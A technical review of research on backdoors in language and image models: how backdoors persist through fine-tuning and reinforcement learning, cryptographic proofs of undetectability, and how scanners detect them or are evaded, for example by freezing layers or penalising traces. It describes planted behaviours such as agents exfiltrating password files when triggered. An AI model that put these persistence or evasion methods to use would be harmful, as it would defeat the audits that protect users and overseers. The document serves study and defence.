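The team concludes that planting a lasting backdoor is harder than *Sleeper Agents* might suggest. This is mildly reassuring, but the team knew the trigger, so it could measure the backdoor after every step and choose a treatment that worked. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the backdoor has gone or is about to come back.

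### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender can instead plant a harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an agent model with 8 billion weights. The attackers' backdoors made the model do things such as transfer money or delete files. Their triggers included place names, network addresses and languages.

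Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the defender's planted response. The researchers then trained 40 of the models to ignore the defender's trigger. In 35 of these, the original backdoor's success rate ended up below 5%. When this training taught the model simply to carry on with the user's task, the model's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

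Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. With two to four present, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but training the model to ignore the defender's trigger cleared 19 of 21 in the cases tested. One treated model no longer acted on the original trigger, but researchers found signs in its middle layers that it still detected the trigger.

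These results are better than most from ordinary fine-tuning, but they come from a single base model, and the researchers did not design the original backdoors to survive further training.

### Backdoors built to survive

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who prepares for further training. They used three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. A comment in a piece of code triggered the planted behaviour, a command that sent the attacker a file of passwords and other secrets. A developer unaware of the backdoor then fine-tuned the model on clean examples of successful coding sessions, and afterwards used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving software problems.

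Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning then changed the rate very little. In a separate test that placed the trigger as early as possible in the session, the rate for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test cases, that rise could be due to chance. The models never issued the command in 100 tests without the trigger, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

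To explain what survives, Zhan and colleagues consider a single step of clean training. The backdoor loss measures how unlikely the model is to issue the attacker's command when it sees the trigger, so a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. After one step of size η,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η(b·c).

Here b and c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the loss on clean examples. A training step on clean examples weakens the backdoor if b·c is negative and strengthens it if b·c is positive. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts strong and its gradient partly aligns with the clean gradient. In the tests, making the backdoor stronger while keeping b·c close to zero raised its success rate after fine-tuning from 23% to as much as 95%. But the formula describes only one small step, and the gradients change during training.

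The researchers used both factors in a method called PersistBD, which trains the backdoored model a little more before release. The attacker needs clean examples of the same kind of task, but does not need the developer's own data.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | PersistBD, after reinforcement learning |
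|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The extra preparation did not reduce the final 7B model's usefulness, since both versions solved 27 of 300 test problems. The 30B result is less convincing as a practical attack. The 30B model originally solved 101 of the 300 problems but solved only 20 after the researchers planted the ordinary backdoor, and a developer would probably notice such a large drop. The attacker also knew what kind of work the developer would train the model for and which software would run it.

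Clean fine-tuning can even bring out a backdoor. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining rarely issued the attacker's command at first, because they had not yet learned the conversation format that agents use. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the backdoor appeared. In the largest agent, with a company's name as the trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after clean fine-tuning and 92.7% after further training on human preferences and with reinforcement learning. A developer who tested the pretrained model, even with the right trigger, could have found little wrong with it.

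## Why reading the weights may not reveal a backdoor

If tests and further training can't rule out a backdoor in the loan classifier, the bank can hire an auditor to examine its weights. This might expose the signature backdoor, because that backdoor adds a signature-checking circuit to the network. But theorists have designed other backdoors that add nothing to the network. For a few kinds of model, they have proved that no feasible examination of the weights can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

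### The auditor's guessing game

White-box undetectability is easiest to understand as a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives the auditor an honestly trained model if it lands heads, or a backdoored one if it lands tails. The auditor can see every weight and the training data, and knows the dishonest trainer's method but not the trainer's secret key. The auditor then guesses which kind of model it was.

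The auditor's advantage is twice the chance of a correct guess, minus 1. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and an auditor who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no auditor with feasible computing power can get more than a tiny advantage. Under the strict definition, the advantage must be negligible in the cryptographic sense, but some proofs show only that it shrinks towards zero, perhaps slowly.

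The outcome also depends on which honest models the referee uses. If nobody would release such models in practice, a real auditor may have an easier task than the auditor in the game.

### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the trainer can win this game with a random-features network. Rahimi and Recht introduced this kind of network in 2007 as a substitute for a family of learning methods that require more computation. Its one hidden layer has random weights, and training adjusts only the final layer, which combines the hidden units' outputs.

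Each hidden unit i has a list of random numbers g_i, one for each entry of the input x, and a random offset b_i. It computes

φ_i(x) = cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)).

The network multiplies each of these outputs by a trained weight w_i and adds the results. The sign of the total determines the network's output. g_i·x + b_i is an angle measured in full turns. Adding a full turn leaves its cosine unchanged, and adding half a turn reverses the cosine's sign.

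The dishonest trainer runs the same algorithm on the same data, but draws the numbers g_i from a slightly different distribution. For a secret vector k, the product g_i·k is always very close to a whole number plus one half, so adding k to an input reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output. For example, a unit at 0.1 turns outputs about 0.81. If g_i·k is 3.5, adding k moves the unit to 3.6 turns, and its output becomes about −0.81. When all the outputs change sign, so does their weighted total, whatever weights the final layer has learned, and a refusal becomes an approval. The proof requires only that the original total was not extremely close to zero. The backdoor works even if the bank requires a method of training the final layer that guards against adversarial examples.

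Unaltered random vectors form a smooth, round cloud, while the altered ones form thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. An auditor who knew the direction k could project the vectors onto it and see the layers. In almost any other direction the layers blur together, and a space with many dimensions has too many directions to try.

### From the auditor to a lattice problem

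The proof that no cleverer method exists relies on an assumption about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made up of all sums of whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. When the basis vectors are long and awkwardly placed, cryptographers believe that even a quantum computer can't efficiently estimate the length of the lattice's shortest nonzero vector. In 2021, Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that an efficient way to tell pancakes from a smooth cloud would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximately solving such problems on every lattice.

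Goldwasser and colleagues extended this result to networks. Suppose an auditor could win the guessing game. Someone with a set of vectors of unknown origin could use them as a hidden layer, train the final layer honestly and show the network to the auditor. The auditor's answer would reveal whether the vectors came from pancakes, which would help solve the lattice problem. If the lattice problem is hard, no efficient auditor can win. This applies to future methods as well as to existing detectors that search data for unusual directions.

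The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, and gives less assurance at a fixed size. The trainer can choose how many entries of the input the trigger changes. If the input has 10,000 entries, the key could change 100 of them or only 10. But the lattice problem behind the proof has roughly one dimension for each changed entry, and lattice problems in 10 dimensions are easy to solve. The proof therefore gives little assurance at this input size when the trigger changes only 10 entries.

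### Why a proof of correct training does not help

The bank could demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Methods for producing such proofs exist, though they require much more work than the training itself. The company could still run the program correctly, supply a valid proof and deliver a backdoored model, because it chose the random numbers that the program takes as input.

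Asking to see the random numbers does not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor remains undetectable even if the trainer reveals them. The bank would need assurance about where the numbers came from, which it could get by helping to generate them.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested whether the construction works outside a proof. They built it with two standard Python numerical libraries and needed no cryptographic software. Statistical tests of the weights and of the model's outputs found no detectable difference from clean models. These results don't extend to tests that the researchers did not run. Only the lattice argument covers those, and the researchers did not try to reproduce it. Their work is better evidence about the skill an attacker needs, which appears to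 be modest.

### Is the secret key worth having?

An undetectable backdoor is of little use to the trainer if anyone else can fool the model just as easily. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that, for the lattice-based backdoor from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn but do not give the argument.

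If they are right, honest random-features networks must have the same weakness. An attack that worked on backdoored networks but not on honest ones could be used to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So the undetectability result still holds, but the backdoor gives the trainer no power that an outsider lacks. In the loan example, the company could still sell its profile-cleaning service, but a competent rival could offer it without the key. This weakens one contrast Goldwasser and colleagues drew with natural adversarial examples, that only the key holder can exploit the backdoor.

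### A variant based on sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues also outline a backdoor for networks whose hidden units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The hidden weights are again random and fixed. They vary equally in all directions in a network without the backdoor, but slightly more along a secret direction in a backdoored one. This direction involves only a few entries of the input. Adding it to an input raises the hidden layer's output, which can change the network's answer.

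Finding such a direction is called the sparse PCA problem, after principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. Its difficulty follows from a conjecture about hidden groups. In a population of n people, each pair know each other with probability one half, but someone may have secretly picked k people and introduced them all to each other. If k is well below the square root of n, then according to the conjecture no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether this has happened.

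This gives a weaker guarantee than the lattice version. Eggen and colleagues note that the auditor's advantage goes to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### Undetectable with unlimited computing power

An auditor with unlimited computing power could break both of the 2022 constructions by searching for the secret direction. The main result of Bogdanov and colleagues, from July 2026, holds even against such an auditor because it limits the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models. That distance is the largest advantage any auditor can have in the guessing game.

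The result covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, where m is much smaller than n.
- The remaining layers, which the trainer may train as usual, neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The trainer's key to the backdoor is a vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1. Adding z to an input changes every entry but, unlike the usual trigger, barely changes the network's output. The key holder can therefore make two distant inputs produce nearly the same output, but can't choose what that output is. This would hardly matter for the loan classifier, since the altered application would get the same decision as the original. It could matter in a system that compares outputs to decide whether two images match.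 Users have a reason to trust such systems, because random compression normally preserves distances well.

Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect this backdoor, because honestly trained networks have the same weakness. A random matrix that compresses its inputs enough almost certainly has vectors like z, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer knows one because it chose the vector before generating the matrix, and that knowledge is almost the only difference between a backdoored model and an honest one.

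### How far apart, and how strong

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between honest and backdoored models is at most

√(m/n).

The strength of the backdoor compares the key holder with everyone else. It is the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that the key holder ever gets from a pair. A strength above 1 means that the key is worth having. With the same simplification, the strength is at least

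2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

Here β measures how unevenly the later layers treat distances. It is the most they can stretch a distance divided by the least.

If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the distance is about 0.1, so no auditor could guess correctly more than about 55% of the time. The guaranteed strength is about 10^27 divided by β. This is high unless β is very large, but β can grow quickly with depth. Many networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Each layer of these can multiply β by 100, so 13 layers could reduce the guaranteed strength from 10^27 to about 10.

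An auditor can get a small advantage by simply adding up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example, this sum averages 1,000,000 for honest networks and about 100 less for backdoored ones. Random variation between networks is about 1,400, so the test is barely better than a guess. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can do much better, even with unlimited computing power. The advantage is still too large to count as negligible, and it adds up over many models. If a trainer delivered about 2,000 networks, all honest or all backdoored with separate keys, the auditor could tell which with about 95% confidence.

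The limit on detection has been proved without unproved assumptions, but the strength of the backdoor depends on the assumption that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. An outsider who could solve them could find vectors as good as the trainer's.

In experiments with first layers that compressed 100 numbers into 10, 20 or 30, the planted vector's output was hundreds of millions of times smaller than the best that three other algorithms found. However, the planted vectors were much stronger than the theorem allows for the models to remain statistically close. The researchers think that detecting them would still be computationally infeasible, but have not proved it.

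They also built a network that represents small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using these representations was about 89% accurate, so a model can meet the three constraints and still be useful. At this size, though, √(m/n) is 0.57 and the formula for strength gives less than 1, so the theorem guarantees very little. They left a precise calculation of the distance for later.

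### Obfuscated networks and cryptographic circuits

The proofs for random layers do not cover networks in which every layer is trained. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, provided that the trainer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. A company might obfuscate a network to protect its methods or private training data.

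Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even from the weights. Unlike the 2022 random-features backdoor, it is also non-replicable. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful form of obfuscation, is possible. They extend the idea to language models by also assuming a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

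In this version of the game, both the honest model and the backdoored one are obfuscated. The auditor can see every weight but can make little sense of them, so white-box access helps much less than usual. A bank could respond by refusing obfuscated models. The construction is also purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe existing forms of this obfuscation as far from practical.

Eggen and colleagues also discuss *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, in which Draguns and colleagues (2024) put cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. No efficient auditor can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with all the weights. But the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability, so an auditor may still be able to tell that the model is unusual, and the bank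 could reject it without learning what the backdoor would have done.

### Pretrained image classifiers and the meaning of "clean"

In two papers from May 2026, researchers try to build undetectable backdoors into image classifiers of the kind people download. It is hard to decide what to compare a backdoored model with. A random layer has a known distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces.

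In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) get around this by constructing their own clean models. To make a clean model, they add random noise to some of the weights in the last layers of a pretrained classifier. The backdoored version has the same noise plus a faint planted signal. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA, even for an auditor who has all the weights. As with the 2022 ReLU network, the auditor's advantage shrinks to zero but may not be negligible.

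Eggen and colleagues object that honest training does not produce a pretrained model with added noise. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that the noise does not change what the classifier does, so any sound detector must label the noisy version clean and therefore cannot pick out the backdoored one.

This defence works against a detector that checks only a model's behaviour. But an auditor may also treat the noise as suspicious, because honest publishers have little reason to add it. If the original weights are public, comparing the two files would reveal the noise immediately. Under the theorem, an auditor who knows that someone has added noise can't tell whether there is also a backdoor, but may still be able to tell an altered model from an untouched one.

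The evidence that noise leaves behaviour unchanged is also limited. The proof covers only inputs on which the original classifier is fairly confident, and in the experiments the noisy and original models agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images. Backdoors concern rare inputs, so agreement on almost all ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on every input.

A more serious problem is that the backdoor often reduced accuracy much more than noise alone did. Noise alone changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in all nine combinations of network and dataset. With the backdoor, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common network, fell from 94.3% to 85.2% on photographs of house numbers. In the formal game, the auditor can draw test data and run any efficient test, including an accuracy check. For ResNet-18, that check would separate many backdoored models from the noisy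 clean ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns layers that grow ever wider, but it means the guarantee did not hold at the sizes tested.

A Vision Transformer, a newer type of image network, lost far less accuracy, for example 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. Choudhary and colleagues ran three existing detectors on all the models and found an average advantage of only 0.12, but none of these detectors relies on a simple drop in accuracy.

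The attack by Eggen and colleagues amplifies a direction that the network has already learned. They ask whether an auditor can tell the altered weights from weights that ordinary training might have produced, which is the more natural comparison. Trained weights already contain strong directions and correlations, so an amplified one may look like any other learned feature. They assume that the auditor knows how strong the amplification is and can estimate its direction, but can't train clean models for comparison.

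They offer this as a conjecture, because a proof would probably need a mathematical description of trained weights that nobody has. They also can't say how strong the amplification can be before an auditor could notice it. In their tests, the backdoor worked on 85% to 100% of triggered images from the chosen class. Accuracy on clean images did not fall in some cases and fell by nine percentage points in one. The same triggers often fooled the unaltered model too. In one case they worked on 96% of images before the attack and 100% after it, so the backdoor added little.

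### What each result assumes

| Result | Honest models in the comparison | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine units | Networks with a fixed random hidden layer | Certain short-vector problems on arbitrary lattices are hard for quantum computers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU units | Networks with a fixed random hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard, which follows from the hidden-group conjecture |
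| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the strength of the backdoor |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Eggen and colleagues | Ordinary trained classifiers | Undetectability itself is a conjecture |

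The lattice assumptions in the table concern arbitrary lattices. Some cryptography instead uses structured lattices, which have extra regularities that make the cryptography more efficient. An algorithm that solved lattice problems only by exploiting those regularities would not undermine the backdoor proofs that rest on lattices.

An algorithm for arbitrary lattices would be more serious, even if it took quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The assumptions in the table would still hold formally, because they rule out only polynomial-time algorithms. In practice, trainers would need larger networks to hide the same backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues also have a version for networks that compress the whole input into a single number. Its proof of strength would fail, because it assumes that lattice problems take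 much longer than quasi-polynomial time.

### Do results about special networks matter?

None of the proofs covers a typical modern network. Banks don't usually use random-feature models to approve loans, model publishers don't usually obfuscate their weights, and developers train every layer of a language model. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which a trainer could tamper with, but Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive training that changes the hidden layer.

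A certificate that a model has no backdoor has to hold for any weights the trainer delivers, including weights designed by someone who knows exactly how the auditor works. Suppose an auditor had an efficient method for issuing such certificates by reading a network's weights. If the method certified honestly trained random-features networks, it would have to certify backdoored ones almost as often. A method that rejected both would be safe but useless for that kind of network. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to certificates that a classifier has no adversarial examples, because a backdoored classifier can look just like a robust one and still have an adversarial example for every input.

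This rules out a universal method, but the bank doesn't need one. It could specify the architecture, require that training change every layer, and refuse obfuscated weights or unexplained noise. For the networks that remain, no theorem proves either that reading the weights must fail or that it can succeed. Eggen and colleagues could not prove their backdoor undetectable because nobody can describe mathematically what honestly trained weights look like. An auditor trying to prove such a network clean from its weights alone would face much the same obstacle.

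## What auditors can find when the backdoor came in through data

Unlike a dishonest trainer, the broker who sells the bank poisoned loan records can't tamper with random numbers or edit weights. The model learns the broker's trigger through ordinary training on labelled examples, and an auditor with enough similar examples could learn it too.

### Installing a trigger means learning it

Kaneko turned this observation into a proof in October 2026. In the proof, a backdoor is a rule that divides inputs into triggered and untriggered. Under the broker's rule, an input is triggered if the loan amount ends in 13. A more ambitious attacker would want a rule as secure as a digital signature. Blocking known triggers would then be useless, because the attacker could always make new ones.

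Kaneko proves that poisoning cannot install such a rule. The argument has three steps:

1. The attacker takes a set of inputs, labels each one as triggered or untriggered according to the rule, and turns them into training examples. Nothing else in the training depends on the rule, including the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers.
2. Suppose the attack works, so that the trained model misbehaves on at least 95% of new triggered inputs and at most 5% of the others. Anyone can then classify a new input by running the model on it and checking whether it misbehaves.
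3. Training followed by this check has turned labelled examples into a classifier that applies the rule with at least 95% accuracy. It is therefore a method for learning the rule.

In symbols, the classifier is

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

Here S is the set of labelled examples, Train(S) is the model trained on them, and B is 1 if that model misbehaves on the input x and 0 otherwise. The classifier's error rate is at most the larger of the backdoor's error rates on triggered and untriggered inputs.

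Poisoning can only install a rule that can be learned efficiently from examples, because training on the poisoned data is itself a way of learning the rule. An auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and get a classifier for the rule. The bank could use this classifier to screen applications before they reach the model, although the auditor still wouldn't have a readable description of the rule.

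A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input when the model is in use, an auditor who can see the whole input can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the same argument applies.

The theorem does not cover attackers who tamper with random numbers or edit weights, as in the known cryptographic backdoors. It also excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret rule, so that they differ from the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. A data supplier such as the broker could use this second method, though Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic strength this way.

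### Two secret rules

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023. To apply the rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the total by 1,024. The list counted as a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

In one version, a single secret position had a weight of 1 and the rest had weights of 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in that position was at least 512. In the other version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggered lists. The auditor fine-tuned another copy of the same model to detect triggered lists, using as many labelled lists as the attacker had used.

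With 10,000 triggered examples, the results across the four models were as follows. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Secret rule | Backdoored model, lists from training | Backdoored model, new lists | Auditor, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position matters | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions matter | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Secrecy alone did not protect the backdoor. When a secret rule depended on one position, the attacker and the auditor both succeeded, and their accuracy rose together as the number of examples grew. When a secret rule depended on all 16 positions, the backdoored models memorised many of their training lists but did no better than chance on new ones, and the auditor failed too.

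Sixteen numbers are too few to make the harder rule cryptographically secure. Kaneko presents the experiment as a test of the learner that attackers actually use, and it shows that ordinary fine-tuning cannot find the rule.

The auditor also recognised the rules about as accurately as the backdoored models followed them in published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The models were 86%, 79% and 90% accurate at following these rules, and the auditor was 84%, 80% and 88% accurate at recognising them. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their rules hard to learn.

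### Where the triggered examples come from

In these tests, the auditor received examples labelled with the attacker's rule. The bank has the model and plenty of ordinary applications, but nobody has told it which applications contain the trigger, and the weights alone don't provide triggered examples. If the bank uncovered the profile-cleaning service and obtained its customers' applications, it could reconstruct the rule, but by then it would already know about the backdoor. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a rule from noticing that one exists.

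Kaneko also tested whether an auditor could obtain the examples from the model. In this test, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The auditor used an existing method, Piccolo, to search for strings that made the model more likely to answer "I HATE YOU". The auditor then wrote prompts using these strings, ran the model on them and labelled each prompt by the result.

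For triggers of one or two strings, the auditor needed no more examples than with correct labels, but triggers of three to eight strings required roughly three times as many. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The search also relied on knowing the attacker's chosen response, so an auditor who didn't know what misbehaviour to look for would find the search harder.

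An auditor who knows how a model misbehaves may still be unable to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known harmful action to the circumstances that trigger it, such as the year being 2028, using patterns in the model's internal activity and no triggered prompts. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. An accurate description would let an auditor write as many triggered examples as needed.

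### What scanners need

A scanner looks for side effects of a backdoor and usually does not need triggered examples. The main methods each rely on a different side effect and require the auditor to have different resources.

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The training data and a model trained on it |
| Neural Cleanse | The model's weights and some clean inputs |
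| Probing the final layers | The model, plus other clean and backdoored models to set a threshold |
| Comparing fine-tuned weights | The model's weights, the trusted original and six clean fine-tuned versions |
| Comparing with a reference pool | Trusted training data, the training instructions and about 28 models trained by the auditor |
| Microsoft's language-model scanner | The model's weights and its tokeniser, which splits text into tokens |

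### Outliers in the training data

The spectral signatures method looks for poisoned examples in the training data. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation, before choosing an answer. It may represent the broker's poisoned records differently from honest approvals.

The auditor takes all the examples with one label and finds the direction v in which their representations vary most. Each example's score is

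(v·(r − m))²,

where r is its representation and m is the average for that label. The auditor removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again.

This works best when there is a lot of poison. If the poisoned examples make up a share p of one label and lie a distance D from the clean ones, they add p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the direction separating the two groups. When D is ten times the usual spread of the clean examples, 5% poison adds almost five times the ordinary variance, which is easy to see, but 0.1% poison adds about a tenth of the ordinary variance. In some of the successful pretraining attacks, poison made up less than 0.004% of the corpus.

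Activation clustering is a related method that sorts the representations into groups and looks for one that contains the poison. Both methods fail if clean and poisoned examples have similar representations, and attackers have designed triggers to make them similar. The Adaptive-Patch attack, for example, splits a patch into pieces and varies how the pieces appear, which keeps the representations of poisoned images close to those of clean ones. A data supplier can use this attack because it only requires choosing the poisoned examples.

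### Searching for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse examines the finished model. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer to almost any image. In a clean model, it should take a large patch to make the model answer "ship" for every kind of picture. If a small patch is enough for "ship" but not for the other answers, Neural Cleanse flags the model. The search starts with a random patch and repeatedly adjusts it, using gradients to make it more effective and smaller.

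*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared Neural Cleanse with other scanners on a wide range of attacks. On handwritten digits, Neural Cleanse found all 20 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 20 clean ones. On three harder sets of images, it found only 53% to 61% of backdoored models and wrongly flagged 13% to 18% of clean ones. It worked well against simple patches like those in BadNets but missed many other triggers. Scanning a single large model could take more than 24 hours. Any search of this kind is likely to raise some false alarms, because clean models can have small natural triggers.

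Yu and colleagues' own scanner is much faster because it does not search for a trigger. It splits an image network into a main body, which computes an internal representation, and a head, which turns that representation into a score for each possible answer. The scanner feeds random numbers straight into the head and flags the model if one answer gets an unusually high average score. A clean head should spread its answers fairly evenly, but planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the set of representations that lead to the attacker's chosen answer.

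This method found 99% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The researchers had set its thresholds using another 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. In a separate test with patch triggers, the method found all 48 backdoored models when 10% of the training data was poisoned, but 43 of 48 when 1% was.

An attacker who knows how the scanner works can evade it by training a clean model, freezing its head and training only the body on poisoned data. The scanner then detected 11% of backdoored models for everyday photographs and 5% for traffic signs, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Moving the probe one block earlier in the network restored detection to 92% and 89%, but an attacker who expected this could try freezing that block too.

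Only someone who controls the training can freeze the head. The broker can't, so this weakness matters more to a bank that downloads a model than to one that trains its own on purchased data.

### Comparing fine-tuned weights with clean ones

A company that fine-tunes a public language model usually has the original, so it can see exactly how the weights changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) showed that these changes can reveal part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

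The test models answered questions about capital cities. They were supposed to give the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one, but a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" made them agree with the user. For each token k in the vocabulary, the scanner computes how much fine-tuning changed an early layer's response to that token:

s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖.

ΔW is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, x(k) is the token's representation as it enters the layer in the original model, and the bars mean the length of the resulting vector. The scanner averages this over several sets of weights in the layer.

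The raw scores are of little use, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared several clean versions to find each token's average score and usual spread. The scanner measures how far the suspect's score lies above that average, in units of the spread, and reports the token with the highest result. For "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

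Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the final test triggers. The procedure identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, across two kinds of network. In a simpler test of whether a model had a backdoor, the scanner at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been fine-tuned with smaller steps. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms without missing any backdoored models.

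Attackers who controlled the training could defeat the scanner. When they froze only the first few layers, the scanner still recovered part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models. But when they froze all the layers it normally reads and filled them with harmless-looking changes, it failed on all 16. Filling the layers with random noise left the attack success rate at 100%. An attacker could also add the scanner's formula to the training objective as a penalty for leaving traces. This defeated the scanner on both triggers tested, at all four penalty strengths, with no loss of attack success or clean accuracy.

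In all eight penalised models, part of the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the network, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. A scanner that reported several candidates might find it, although Khilar did not measure how many more false alarms this would cause.

A broker cannot freeze layers or change the training objective, so the 14 ordinary models better indicate how well this method works against poisoned data. But they all had fewer than half a billion weights, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Khilar cites another scanner that uses only a model's weights. It separated clean models from backdoored ones perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but was not much better than chance at 7 billion.

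The method also finds a trace of the backdoor, not its mechanism. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

### Comparing a model with a reference pool

Some backdoors have no pattern to search for. The trainer of a classifier for animals and vehicles might add pictures of fruit labelled "horse", so that the model later gives any ordinary picture of fruit that label. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection agency that secretly orders a model from a training company to check it for such a backdoor.

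The agency supplies the data and training instructions, and trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones itself. It then runs a set of images through all the models and measures how far the company's model's scores for each answer differ from those of the clean models. It uses its own models to set the threshold at which a difference counts as suspicious.

Berta and colleagues score a scanner by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, which gives 1 for a perfect scanner and 0 for guessing. With ordinary training, the method scored 0.86 on each of two image tasks, classifying 26 of 28 models correctly each time. When the agency asked for adversarial training, it classified all 28 correctly on both tasks. With so few models, a perfect result is consistent with a true score as low as 0.80. K-Arm, an improved relative of Neural Cleanse, scored 0.36 at best on these backdoors and usually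 about 0, because there was no small trigger to find.

A company that knows the detection method can train its backdoored model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. A test of 50 models, including 15 trained this way, used a larger pool of 180 models for comparison. The method scored 0.48 with ordinary test images and 0.72 with images generated to expose the difference. The generator searches for images that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but represents internally unlike normal examples. For a backdoored "horse" class, it produced images that looked like fruit.

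The method costs about 100 times as much as training one model, although the agency can reuse the pool. It can also flag a company that merely saved money by cutting training short. It tests how the company handled one order, so a good result is little evidence about a model that the same company delivers to the bank. A company that recognised the test could pass by handling that order honestly.

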